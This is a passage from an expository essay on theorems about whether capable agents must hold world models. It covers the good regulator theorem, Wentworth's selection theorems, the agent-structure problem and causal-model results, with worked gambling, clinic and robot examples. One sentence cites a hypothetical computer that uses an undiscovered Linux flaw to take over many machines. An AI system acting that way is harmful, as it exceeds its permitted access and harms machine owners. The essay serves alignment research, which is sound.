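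This limits what the five states could contribute to an argument about planning, because a planner has to compare actions it may never have taken. Li and colleagues' definition has the same limit, because it requires only that a network represent the current state of the world. They leave the effects of actions to future work. The blindfold chess program can pass their test without predicting what any move would lead to. An argument that an AI system plans therefore needs evidence that the system has a model in the reinforcement learning sense, which predicts the results of different actions, and that it uses those predictions to choose.

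## Proving that memory must hold a model

The blindfold chess program has to remember the board because its opponent's moves arrive one at a time. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* first makes repairs to Conant and Ashby's result that still concern only behaviour. It then uses an arrangement similar to the chess program's to prove that a regulator must store information about its system. Others have since called this the "Gooder Regulator" theorem.

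Suppose a gambler looks at the sky in the morning. At noon a friend offers a bet on whether it will rain that evening, and the gambler has to take it or refuse. By then the morning sky has gone, and the gambler has only a memory of it. Wentworth's theorem describes such cases with six variables:

- X, the first observation. Here it is the morning sky.
- M, the summary of X that the agent keeps.
- Y, the later information, which decides what problem the agent faces. Here it is the bet on offer.
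- S, the state of the system, which is rain or no rain.
- R, the agent's action.
- Z, the outcome, which is what the gambler wins or loses.

The outcome can depend on the action, the state and the problem, but not directly on the first observation. For example, the friend pays out if it rains, whatever colour the sky was in the morning.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent's decisions maximise expected utility.
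- Information arrives in stages, and the agent has to keep what it needs from X until it has seen Y and acts.
- M contains the least information that still allows optimal decisions, measured by its entropy.
- The problems are varied enough. Whenever two observations lead to different posteriors on S, at least one possible Y calls for different actions after them.

Under these conditions, M corresponds one to one with the posterior. Two observations leave the same summary in memory if and only if they give the same probabilities for the states of the system.

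### The proof

Call the agent's complete list of responses to an observation, with one action for each problem it might face, its strategy. After seeing x and then y, the agent should choose the action r that maximises

Σ P(s|x) u(r, s, y),

where the sum runs over the possible states s, and u(r, s, y) is the average value of taking action r in state s when the problem is y. Assume for now that there is always a single best action. The proof then has four steps.

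1. Observations with the same posterior get the same strategy because, as in Wentworth's earlier repair, the observation enters the sum only through P(s|x).
2. Observations with different posteriors get different strategies, because the fourth condition guarantees at least one problem in which the best actions differ.
3. Observations with different posteriors leave different summaries. When the agent acts, it has only M and Y. If two observations left the same summary, the agent would respond identically to both in every problem, and in at least one problem it would be wrong about one of them.
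4. Observations with the same posterior leave the same summary. The agent treats them alike anyway, so separate summaries would take up memory without improving any decision.

Wentworth assumes a single best action mainly to keep the proof short. If taking a bet and refusing it were equally good, the gambler could take it after a clear sky and refuse it after a hazy one at no loss. But the gambler would have to remember which sky it had been, and an agent that stores the minimum won't do that. If ties are allowed, the fourth condition must be slightly stronger and require that, for any two different posteriors, some problem has no action that is best under both.

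The proof also assumes that Y gives no evidence about S. If the friend offers generous odds only when a dry evening is likely, the bet is a clue to the weather. The gambler can combine this clue with a remembered posterior by Bayes' rule, so remembering the posterior is still enough unless the friend chose the bet by looking at the same morning sky.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* treats regulator theorems as corollaries of Wentworth's earlier minimal map theorem, which states that the posterior is the smallest summary of some data that keeps everything relevant to a given question. Wentworth does rely on this idea, but the minimal map theorem assumes that the summary keeps all the data's information about S, whereas the two-stage theorem derives that requirement from the need to do well at every problem. An alignment argument needs this derivation because developers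 select AI systems mostly for performance rather than for what they remember.

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), a forum post, gives a second proof, for an agent that must be ready for any payoffs. If the agent's memory merges two observations with different posteriors, we can always construct a bet whose best action depends on which observation the agent made, so the agent does worse on that bet than it could have. The fourth condition holds automatically for such an agent. The post relates this to David Blackwell's theorem in decision theory that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a degraded version of the first.

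### Two bets on the weather

Suppose the morning sky can look four ways, all equally likely, and the friend has two bets. The even bet wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the probability of rain is p, this bet is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the gambler should take it when p is above 0.5. The steep bet wins 1 if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't. It is worth 4p − 3 on average, so the gambler should take it only when p is above 0.75.

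| Morning sky | Probability of rain | Even bet | Steep bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Hazy | 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cloudy | 0.6 | Take | Refuse |
| Black | 0.9 | Take | Take |

If the friend only ever offers the even bet, the gambler needs to remember only "take" or "refuse". Each comes up half the time, so the memory holds 1 bit. It doesn't hold the posterior, because it is the same for a 60% chance of rain as for a 90% chance.

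If the friend may offer either bet, the gambler has to distinguish cloudy skies from black ones. The memory now needs three summaries, with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, so it holds ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. These summaries match the three posteriors one to one, as the theorem says. The sky holds 2 bits. The other half bit distinguishes clear skies from hazy ones, and the gambler doesn't need it because the chance of rain is the same under both.

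Two bets are enough here only because there are three posteriors. If some skies meant a 30% chance of rain, the gambler would refuse both bets after seeing them, just as after a clear sky, and would have no reason to remember the difference. A take-it-or-leave-it bet on rain has a single threshold, so separating a hundred posteriors would require at least 99 such bets. The fourth condition is therefore very demanding when the evidence can lead to many different posteriors, and more so when the state has more than two possible values.

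### An arbitrary code

The gambler could store the three cases as "low", "middle" and "high", or as "walnut", "Tuesday" and "seven". Both codes satisfy the theorem because they have the same entropy and support the same bets. A network could likewise encode its posterior so that only a very complicated function would recover it. Such a network could satisfy Wentworth's theorem but not Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which requires the function to be simple.

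The correspondence also does not give M any internal structure that resembles the system's. Wentworth acknowledged this in the comments under his post. He called the theorem a side project and said he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment.

*Natural Abstraction* goes further and disputes Wentworth's claim that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". Suppose the gambler moves to a drier city, where the same four skies mean probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.55 and 0.8. The same three summaries and the same bets are still optimal. Someone who knew only which skies led to which summary could not tell the two cities apart, so M doesn't store the probabilities.

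According to the post, they are in M and the policy taken together. An agent that can respond optimally to any payoffs has to "know" what each summary implies about the state, but that knowledge can be in the part that makes decisions, and a designer could have built it in. With only two bets, the policy shows only that the middle summary stands for a probability between 0.5 and 0.75.

The objection doesn't invalidate Wentworth's proof, which needs only that different posteriors correspond to different summaries, but it does affect what a researcher can learn from a memory alone. It also shows how much M differs from a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, since the gambler's memory concerns the evening's weather and contains nothing about the consequences of any action.

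Wentworth's later restatement is stronger than his proof. *Some existing selection theorems*, from September 2021, says that the system's internal structure "includes an explicit Bayesian world model". "Explicit" suggests a model that one could find and read. The same post notes that the theorem justifies calling one of the agent's parts the model only if the parts are arranged as in the theorem's diagram. The theorem can reach a conclusion about the agent's internal structure because it assumes that everything the agent learns from X has to pass through M.

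### Weights as memory

The reader who called a network's weights a model of the world was preparing a summary for an AI alignment newsletter, which came out eight days after Wentworth's post. In the summary, the reader treats the training data as X and the weights as M, and argues that if training is optimal, the weights must contain everything in the data that is needed to classify new images. If every aspect of the world matters for optimal performance, the weights must contain all the information about the world that the data can provide. If they also contain nothing unnecessary, they contain exactly that information.

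Wentworth asked for four changes to the draft. He would have defined S as whatever the network has to predict, rather than the world in general. He pointed out that M holds the information in X that is relevant to S, which may be much less than the information S contains. The gambler's memory, for instance, isn't enough to tell whether it will rain.

His third correction was to the requirement that every aspect of S be relevant. This is too weak, because something can affect the outcome without affecting the best decision. A storm that halved every win and every loss would affect the gambler's income, but the gambler would accept the same bets and could forget all evidence of storms. The condition must instead be that a change in the posterior changes the optimal strategy.

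Finally, Wentworth wanted the summary to stress that information arrives in two steps. The strategy includes a response to every possible problem, and if any one of those responses changes, the agent must remember something. With only one problem, it is much less plausible that every difference in the posterior would matter. The reader had meant the new test images to convey this, and added that new inputs stop M from just storing the answers.

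The reader also objected that S was a function of X in Wentworth's set-up, but then found that Wentworth had explicitly dropped this assumption, and admitted to having skimmed the math. Wentworth didn't love the revised summary but called it "good enough".

Even the corrected version is hard to apply to a real network. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors but does not minimise the information in its weights. A network can memorise individual training examples alongside general knowledge. Two training runs on the same data also end with different weights if their random starting weights differ, so the weights cannot correspond one to one with what the data imply.

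A further difficulty with "the weights are a model" is that the theorem doesn't identify which features of the weights carry the information. It compares the summaries that different observations would have produced. Applied to weights, this means that data supporting different conclusions would have produced different networks, but someone examining a finished network has only one set of data and one set of weights.

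A weaker claim still holds. If a network could not classify new images before training but can afterwards, its weights must carry information from the training data that is relevant to those images. This claim about storage is enough for some purposes, but hardly anyone would have doubted it before 2021.

### Networks that keep everything

We can also apply the theorem to what a network stores during a task. X is then the input so far, and M is what the network carries forward in its activations. Whether the theorem fits depends on the type of network.

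A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and carries a state of fixed size from each step to the next. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) says, in almost the same terms as Wentworth's theorem, that such a network must select what to keep before the question arrives. A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, keeps a record of every earlier piece of its input and can access any of them. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers often postpone selecting the relevant data until it is needed.

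A transformer is thus like a gambler who photographs the morning sky and studies the picture at noon. The photograph contains enough information to work out the posterior. Any optimal agent facing varied enough problems must keep that much, because the argument that different posteriors need different summaries doesn't use the limit on memory. But without the third condition, the theorem doesn't show whether the gambler has estimated the chance of rain or only kept the picture.

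The same looseness appears in some definitions from machine learning. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. The complete past satisfies this definition. To get something more compact, the paper adds a training objective that makes a transformer predict its own next internal state, apparently to avoid relying on ordinary training for this.

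Recurrent networks fit the theorem better, though their fixed-size state sets only an upper limit on memory. A network that needs ten bits is barely constrained by a state that can hold a thousand. A tighter limit may help. In one illustration from *When Less Memory Helps*, a recurrent model called RWKV-7 fills in the hidden part of a handwritten digit, while a transformer reproduces only the pixels it received.

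A network that updates its memory step by step may also have to store more than its decisions seem to require. Suppose the gambler reads a barometer every hour and suspects that it is broken. No bet pays out on whether the barometer works, but the gambler has to judge this to interpret the next reading. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) makes this argument about language models trained further with rewards. A recurrent model has to carry such distinctions from step to step, whereas a transformer can recompute what it needs from the original text. Distinctions that affect neither the reward nor later updates are "free". No policy that the training favours needs them, and whether they survive depends on the details of optimisation. Wentworth's third condition would require all free distinctions to disappear.

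Some transformer-based agents come closer to the theorem's set-up. An agent that works for many hours may accumulate more text than it can process at once, and continue from a summary of its earlier work. That summary is a real bottleneck. It is in ordinary language, so it is easier to read than activations, but it need not be minimal or complete.

### Conditions that hold only roughly

No one has shown that any large trained network makes optimal decisions, and an agent that falls slightly short of optimal can need much less memory. If the friend offers each of the two bets half the time, the best possible gambler wins 0.2 per day on average. A gambler who remembers only whether the sky was black refuses every bet after a cloudy sky and wins 0.175. This gambler's regret, as a fraction of the best possible winnings, is 0.125, and the memory holds 0.81 bits instead of 1.5.

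If the steep bet comes up only one day in a hundred, a gambler who merges cloudy and black skies still plays the even bet perfectly and gains nothing from the steep one. Because the steep bet is so rare, the regret is only about 0.006, and the gambler achieves about 99.4% of the possible winnings without storing the posterior.

Good performance requires an agent to keep a distinction only if forgetting it would cause a larger shortfall than the agent actually has. When the two bets are equally common, merging any different posteriors loses at least 12.5% of the winnings. A gambler who always stores the same summary for the same sky and has lower regret than that must therefore keep all three posteriors distinct. *What Capable Agents Must Know* derives belief-like memory from low average regret in a more general setting.

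An agent with too little memory to hold the full posterior need not hold an approximate version of it either. *Natural Abstraction* shows that no single summary is then best for all payoffs. For example, a gambler limited to two summaries should group cloudy skies with black ones if the steep bet comes up on fewer than a quarter of days, and with clear and hazy ones if it comes up more often.

It also gives a more extreme example, in which the environment has two unrelated features, one with four possible values and one with five. An agent can get what it wants by matching its action to either feature, but matching the four-valued one fails 1% of the time. An agent whose memory allows four summaries should store the four-valued feature. An agent with room for five should store the five-valued feature instead. A researcher who had studied the smaller agent's memory would find none of the same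 information in the larger agent's.

The theorem assumes that training presents a variety of problems, and anyone who applies it has to defend that assumption for the particular system. The assumption is more plausible for a general assistant than for a spam filter, but even a general assistant may never meet a task that depends on certain facts about its environment. One commenter under Wentworth's post suggested that the variety could also come from an agent's own aims, since an agent that seeks power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals, has to estimate how well it would do at each of them. Neither the commenter nor Wentworth proved a theorem along these lines there, but Wentworth expected one to hold, though he thought it might be interesting only for agents that can't see the full state of their environment.

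Another commenter saw a conflict between keeping memory minimal and handling unfamiliar problems. An agent that knows only roughly what it will face should keep some information it has not needed so far. On this view, a well-designed agent would deliberately violate the third condition.

Experiments can show how close trained networks come. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks of five designs to estimate the future reward of each action in environments whose full state the networks could not see. Because they had the exact rules of each environment, they could compute the correct posterior, or approximate it with a set of sample states where positions were continuous. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between this posterior and the network's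 memory, which is how many bits of information each carries about the other. Mutual information suits this comparison because it does not change when the memory is recoded one to one.

As the networks learned, their memories carried more information about the parts of the posterior that mattered for good decisions and less about the parts that didn't. Networks whose memories had higher mutual information with the posterior also tended to earn more reward. Both halves of Wentworth's correspondence therefore appeared to some degree in networks that were not optimal. The decline in irrelevant information is more surprising, since the training rule did not penalise storing it. However, mutual information doesn't measure how the memory encodes the posterior, and the experiments of Lambrechts and colleagues don't show that a researcher who didn't know the environment's rules could have found the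 posterior.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers trained to predict the joint record of two systems that respond to each other's outputs. The transformers represented the posterior for each system in a form that a linear function could recover, and their predictions depended on this representation. Wentworth's theorem gives no reason to expect this result, because a transformer can look back at the whole record and the theorem allows any encoding.

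## The search for selection theorems

Seven months after publishing his two-stage theorem, Wentworth proposed that other researchers look for more results of the same kind. In *Selection Theorems*, a forum post from September 2021, he defined a selection theorem as a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or a market in which unprofitable firms close. He expected good enough theorems to take researchers most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment.

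### The form of a selection theorem

A selection theorem draws conclusions about what Wentworth calls an agent's type signature. Programmers use this term for a statement of what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. For an agent, the type signature answers three questions:

- Representation: what are the agent's main components, and what mathematical object describes each of them?
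- Interfaces: what passes between the components, and between them and the world?
- Embedding: which physical parts of the system are these components?

Most theorems assume some of the answers and derive the others. The two-stage theorem, for example, derives the representation (a probability distribution) but assumes the embedding, because its diagram already labels one part of the agent as memory.

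Two days later, in *Some existing selection theorems*, Wentworth listed results that fit this description. The one most directly about selection is the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. Suppose many traders bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each trader always stakes the same fraction of their money on heads. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, but a trader who does this loses everything the first time the coin lands tails. A trader who stakes half loses about 3% per bet in the long run. The best fraction is 20%, which gains about 2% per bet. After enough bets, nearly all the money belongs to traders who stake about 20%, whatever they were trying to achieve.

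At even odds the best fraction is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of heads. Someone who knows that a trader survived this selection can therefore work out p from the trader's stakes. This is an information claim. But the trader need not have estimated p, since a trader who staked a fifth of their money out of superstition would have done just as well when p is 0.6.

Wentworth's list also includes the coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not equivalent to maximising expected utility is strictly worse than some other strategy. They usually assume that the agent has something like money to bet with and no internal state that affects its preferences. Financial markets have such a state, and Wentworth thinks they behave more like a committee of utility maximisers than like a single maximiser.

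Wentworth's selection theorems include some that only give properties of the best possible agents and don't describe any selection. Such a theorem applies to a trained system only if training gets close to the best. The hunter who starts with the worst aim and accepts only small improvements never gets close. Linda Linsefors mentioned an exception in the comments, a theorem she had proved with Caspar Oesterheld and others about how certain learning algorithms behave when results depend on the agent's probability of taking each action as well as on the action it takes. Wentworth agreed that it was a selection theorem.

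In a long, mostly enthusiastic review of *Selection Theorems*, a reader called DragonGod worried that the programme assumes too much by looking for agents at all. A language model that has only learned to predict text may not be an agent, so a theorem about agents might not apply to it. DragonGod would have preferred theorems about whatever an optimisation process produces.

### World models, modules and search

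In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, from October 2021, Wentworth listed the properties he hoped to derive. For world models, he wanted to know which variables a model contains and how they correspond to things in the world, such as pencils and cars. He also wanted to exclude trivial descriptions. In the comments, he said he would like to know the sense in which E. coli approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock doesn't.

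Wentworth takes his argument for search from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on trained systems that are themselves optimisers. Suppose there are 1,024 possible strategies, so finding the right one means halving the list ten times. If the same strategy is right everywhere, training can do all ten halvings, and the system never has to choose. But if the right strategy depends on facts that only become available after training, the system has to do some of the halvings itself. However, the system could instead look up its strategy in a table with an entry for each possible observation, so the argument also needs the premise that such a table would be too big or too hard to learn.

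Wentworth also expected selection to favour modular systems, whose parts affect one another only through narrow interfaces. Simulated evolution has produced modular systems when the goals varied in a modular way. He also argued that training, which proceeds in small steps, tends to find broad optima, where most small changes do little harm. Modular systems, he argued, have broader optima because most changes affect only one module.

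He supports the last point with a calculation that appears to have the wrong sign. For a peak with two parameters, he measures breadth by ab − c², where a and b are the curvatures in the two parameters and c is the interaction between them. He notes that this quantity is largest when c is zero and concludes that the peak is then broadest. But larger values mean a narrower peak. If a and b are both 2, the quantity is 4 with no interaction and 3 with an interaction of 1, and the region of nearly optimal parameters is about 15% larger in the second case. (His conclusion does hold if we measure breadth only in the steepest direction, because the interaction makes that direction steeper.)

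### Behaving like an agent and being built like one

Wentworth was most interested in whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question posed by Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a theorem showing that it does. The theorem would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process.

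*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) explains what would count as a solution. The world model has to be a distinct part of the system that interacts with the rest only by taking in observations and answering queries from the search process. Wentworth would give "zero credit" to a theorem showing only that a system behaves as if it had such parts, and he gave the good regulator theorem as an example.

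In the comments, Alex Flint described an algorithm that makes such a theorem hard to prove. It starts with any plan and generates many possible worlds. It scores each world by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work in that world, giving more weight to worlds with better scores. After enough repetitions, it should arrive at the same plan as a system that first worked out how likely each world was and then searched for a plan. But its memory never contains its overall beliefs about the world. Flint conceded that this algorithm would generally need more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

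Flint also imagined a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses an undiscovered flaw in Linux to take over many other machines. It would affect a large part of the world without a model or a plan. Adam Jermyn replied that this computer isn't robust, because it would fail once someone patched the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another one.

Alex Altair tried to state the problem mathematically in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). He imagines running every possible policy in many environments and discarding those that perform badly. The environments have to be varied, because a policy that always follows the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops. A lookup table could still perform well, so he also discards policies with long descriptions. If each observation is a single bit, a table covering every sequence of 30 observations needs more than a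 billion rows, while a program that models and plans might be short.

Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a policy could have, given its length, performance and running time. He says this is "still not a conjecture", because he hasn't defined agent structure or most of the other terms. The theorems researchers have proved are mostly about an easier question, which is how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment.

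### A causal model from robust decisions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model consists of a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

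Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an infection. The infection gives 75% of them a fever, and 10% of the other patients have a fever for another reason. The causal graph has one arrow, from infection to fever. But a model with the arrow reversed fits the clinic's records equally well. In that model, 42.5% of patients have a fever, the fever causes an infection in about 88% of them, and about 22% of the rest have an infection for another reason.

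The two models make different predictions about interventions, which are changes that someone makes from outside the system. If we give every patient a fever by putting them in a sauna, the correct model predicts that 50% will be infected and the reversed model predicts 88%.

A doctor now has to choose between two treatments without examining the patients. An antibiotic is worth 4 points to an infected patient, but its side effects cost every patient 1 point. A fever pill is worth 2 points to a patient with a fever and nothing to anyone else. This table shows how many points better the antibiotic is than the pill:

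| | No fever | Fever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not infected | −1 | −3 |
| Infected | 3 | 1 |

For the patients in the sauna, the pill is better by an average of 1 point. A doctor who believed the reversed model would give them the antibiotic.

Richens and Everitt's proof works backwards from such choices. Suppose an observer knows the table of points but not how infection and fever are related. The observer tells the doctor about a ward where a share q of the patients come from a group that someone has deliberately infected, and the rest are uninfected people with a fever. The doctor knows q but not which patient is which. The pill is better when q is small, and the antibiotic is better when q is close to 1. A doctor who always chooses the better treatment switches at q = 2/3.

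At the switching point, the gains and losses balance. The antibiotic is 3 points worse for the uninfected third of the ward, so it must be 1.5 points better on average for the other two thirds. For an infected patient it is 1 point better with a fever and 3 points better without one. An average of 1.5 therefore means that 75% of the infected group have a fever. The observer can repeat this with other groups:

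| What someone does to the first group | The other group in the ward | Share of the first group at which the doctor switches | What the observer learns about the first group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infects them | Uninfected, with a fever | 0.67 | 75% have a fever |
| Cures any infection | Infected, without a fever | 0.71 | 10% have a fever |
| Gives them a fever | Infected, without a fever | 0.75 | 50% are infected |
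| Removes any fever | Uninfected, with a fever | 0.75 | 50% are infected |

Changing who is infected changes how many patients have a fever, but changing who has a fever leaves the infection rate at 50%. So the arrow must run from infection to fever, and the observer now also knows all the probabilities. For larger graphs, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the score and work back along the arrows. For each variable, they fix all the others at various values and see which ones affect it.

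The theorem has three main conditions:

- The agent must do well under every local intervention on the environment's variables, and under every mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a fixed value or raising every patient's temperature by one degree.
- No single policy may be best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.
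- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score.

The second condition excludes the hunter with the wide shot, whose rule is best however the birds fly, and so avoids the trivial case that the 1970 theorem allows. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments, because a variable's effects on the agent's score could exactly cancel out on average.

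The third condition excludes most control and reinforcement learning tasks, including the maintenance robot's. Medical treatment normally violates it too, so the example scores each treatment directly and leaves out its effect on the infection. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to such tasks. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, so someone has probably extended it.

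The first condition is very demanding, even though it allows the agent to know which change has occurred. It also limits what training can achieve. The clinic's records fit both models, so a doctor who learned only from them could not tell which treatment to give the patients in the sauna, and more data of the same kind would not help. Training could produce a robust doctor only if the data, or some further assumption, established which way the arrow runs.

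Richens and Everitt also cover agents that aren't optimal. They measure regret as the absolute shortfall in expected utility, not as a fraction of the best achievable. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. For example, a doctor who switched at 0.7 instead of 2/3 would never lose more than 0.15 points per patient in that ward, but the observer would conclude that 86% of infected patients have a fever instead of 75%. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables like infection and fever, and measured how its errors depended on regret.

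In the paper's more careful wording, the agent has learned a policy that is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This claim concerns only the information in the policy, so a doctor could satisfy the theorem by looking up the switching point for every possible ward in a long list, without representing the fact that infection causes fever. The result also depends heavily on the observer, who chooses the wards and supplies the table of points.

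### How much one optimal policy reveals

Most agents are not robust to every change in their environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how many bits of information an agent's policy carries about its environment if the agent is optimal for just one reward in that one environment.

Suppose a machine is either running or broken, and in either state a robot can oil it or tighten its bolts. Each combination of state and action has some chance of leading to a running machine at the next step, and these four chances describe the environment. The robot earns a reward whenever the machine is running, so its best policy is to take the action with the higher chance in each state.

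If we know nothing about the four numbers, each of the robot's four possible policies is equally likely to be the best. Suppose we then learn that the best policy is to oil a running machine and tighten the bolts of a broken one. We now know which of the two numbers is larger in each state, which is 2 bits of information, but we still don't know the numbers themselves. Tightening the bolts might repair a broken machine 90% of the time or 2% of the time.

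Harwood and colleagues prove that the same calculation works for any environment with n states and m actions. The agent sees the current state, has no memory and never acts randomly, so its policy assigns one action to each state, and there are mⁿ possible policies. The reward can be any non-constant function of the state. The agent can maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its long-run average reward, or a total that gives less weight to later rewards. They assume a uniform prior, so every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely at the start. The optimal policy then carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

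The proof uses a symmetry between policies:

1. Take any two policies, A and B, and any environment. In every state where A and B choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions.
2. Policy B now produces exactly the same behaviour in the new environment as A did in the old one. If A was the best policy in the old environment, B is the best in the new one.
3. Swapping labels does not change the volume of a set of environments, and repeating the swap undoes it. The environments in which A is best therefore take up exactly as much of the space of possible environments as those in which B is best.
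4. Environments with two equally good best policies take up no volume, in the same way that a line has no area. The mⁿ policies therefore divide the whole space into mⁿ equal regions.
5. Learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities to one of these regions, which is worth log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

In the fourth step, the most laborious, Harwood and colleagues show that the difference in performance between two policies is a smooth enough function of the transition probabilities that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing an environment in which one policy does better than the other.

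With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion, so specifying the best one takes 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits. Describing the environment requires the probabilities of 20 possible next states for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. Each set of 20 probabilities must add up to 1, so only 19 are free, which makes 1,900 free parameters. Recording just one bit about each parameter would take 1,900 bits, about 40 times as many as the policy. With 200 states, the policy takes about 464 bits and the environment has 199,000 free parameters, so the policy contains an even smaller share of the information needed to describe a larger environment.

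The limit is 46 bits because writing down one of 95 trillion policies takes that much space. Harwood and colleagues show that a policy of this kind cannot carry more under any prior. By symmetry, it carries the full 46 bits if the prior treats all the actions alike. But if we thought tightening the bolts was 90% likely to be the better action for a broken machine, the robot's choice in that state would give us only 0.47 bits on average instead of 1.

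Every policy carries the same amount of information, even a constant one. If the best robot always oils the machine, we learn that oiling is the better action in both states, which is again worth 2 bits. Likewise, if the hunter's optimal rule is to always fire the wide shot, we learn that no other shot does better on either flight path, though not how often birds fly left. The number of bits therefore measures what an observer learns from the fact that a policy is optimal, not how much the policy responds to its surroundings or what the agent stores.

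Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form of any internal model. They leave several cases to future work: agents with memory, random policies, hidden states, and policies that are only nearly optimal. An agent that can pursue many goals may reveal much more about its environment than one with a single reward. Richens and colleagues use this in their 2025 theorem to recover the transition probabilities themselves.

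### From forum posts to papers

Academic papers took up Wentworth's criticism of the 1970 theorem before they took up his programme. Richens and Everitt write that "some imagination is needed" to conclude from the theorem that good controllers have models, since the policy it guarantees could be trivial. They cite *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* for this point and suggest that their own result is "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem". Someone then published an illustrated summary of their paper on the forums, with a link to Wentworth's October 2021 list.

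Some of the people who had worked on the agent structure problem brought it into the literature. Altair's 2024 post came out of a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Harwood took part in the camp that year and wrote that he had been thinking about the same problem. Their 2026 paper with Faustino cites Altair's post for the problem but does not cite Wentworth or Conant and Ashby.

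*What Capable Agents Must Know*, also from 2026, has "selection theorems" in its subtitle and credits Wentworth for this style of argument. It repeats the criticism that a constant policy can be enough for good regulation. This paper and the one by Harwood and colleagues cite each other.

The theorems of Richens and Everitt and of Harwood and colleagues would both get zero credit by Wentworth's 2022 standard, because they concern behaviour and not internal structure. The first version of Harwood and colleagues' paper, from February 2026, was titled *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. By July the title no longer mentioned world models. The theorem was the same, and the later title describes it more accurately, although the abstract still described the result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires.

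## Recovering the environment from a general agent's policy

To recover the transition probabilities themselves, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent accepts many goals and does reasonably well at all of them. An observer can then change the goal in small steps and note where the agent's choice changes. The observer in Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem used a similar method, but changed the mix of patients on a ward instead of the goal.

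Planning uses an environment and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an environment and a policy to infer the goal. The 2025 theorem covers the remaining case, inferring the environment from a goal and a policy.

### Environments, goals and agents

The environment is a controlled Markov process, which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, with no built-in reward. Let P be any one of these probabilities, such as the chance that oiling a faulty machine gets it running. Richens and colleagues make four assumptions about the environment:

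- It is finite, with a limited number of states and at least two actions.
- It is stationary, so the transition probabilities never change, and they depend only on the current state and action.
- The agent always sees the full state.
- Some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other.

The last assumption excludes anything irreversible. A robot that can drive off a cliff violates it.

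A simple goal is a set of desired states or actions with a time limit, which can be now, the next step or eventually. Goals combine in sequence, where the agent has to achieve one before the next, or as alternatives, where achieving either is enough. For example, the maintenance robot may repair the machine in five prescribed steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so this goal has a depth of 5. If a step has to produce a certain result immediately and doesn't, that route fails, even if the robot could have tried again.

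The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its competence is defined by two parameters, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, so δ is an upper limit on regret. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or about whether its preferences are consistent.

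### The error bound

Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The factor P(1 − P) measures how unpredictable the transition is. It is largest when P is 0.5 and zero when the result is certain. The factor n − 1 reduces the error as the agent handles deeper goals, but halving the error takes about four times the depth. The factor 1 − δ increases the error for agents that fail more often.

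Depth and reliability can substitute for each other, because only the product of the last two factors matters. An agent with δ = 0.9 and a depth of 501 has the same bound as a perfect agent with a depth of 51. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than the formula suggests, with one part proportional to 1/n and the other to δ/√n.

### Finding the point where the choice flips

Suppose oiling a faulty machine gets it running with probability 0.3, and an observer who doesn't know this wants to find out from the robot's policy. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

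- Oil something now, then get at most k successes in ten tries at oiling the faulty machine.
- Tighten a bolt now, then get more than k successes in ten such tries.

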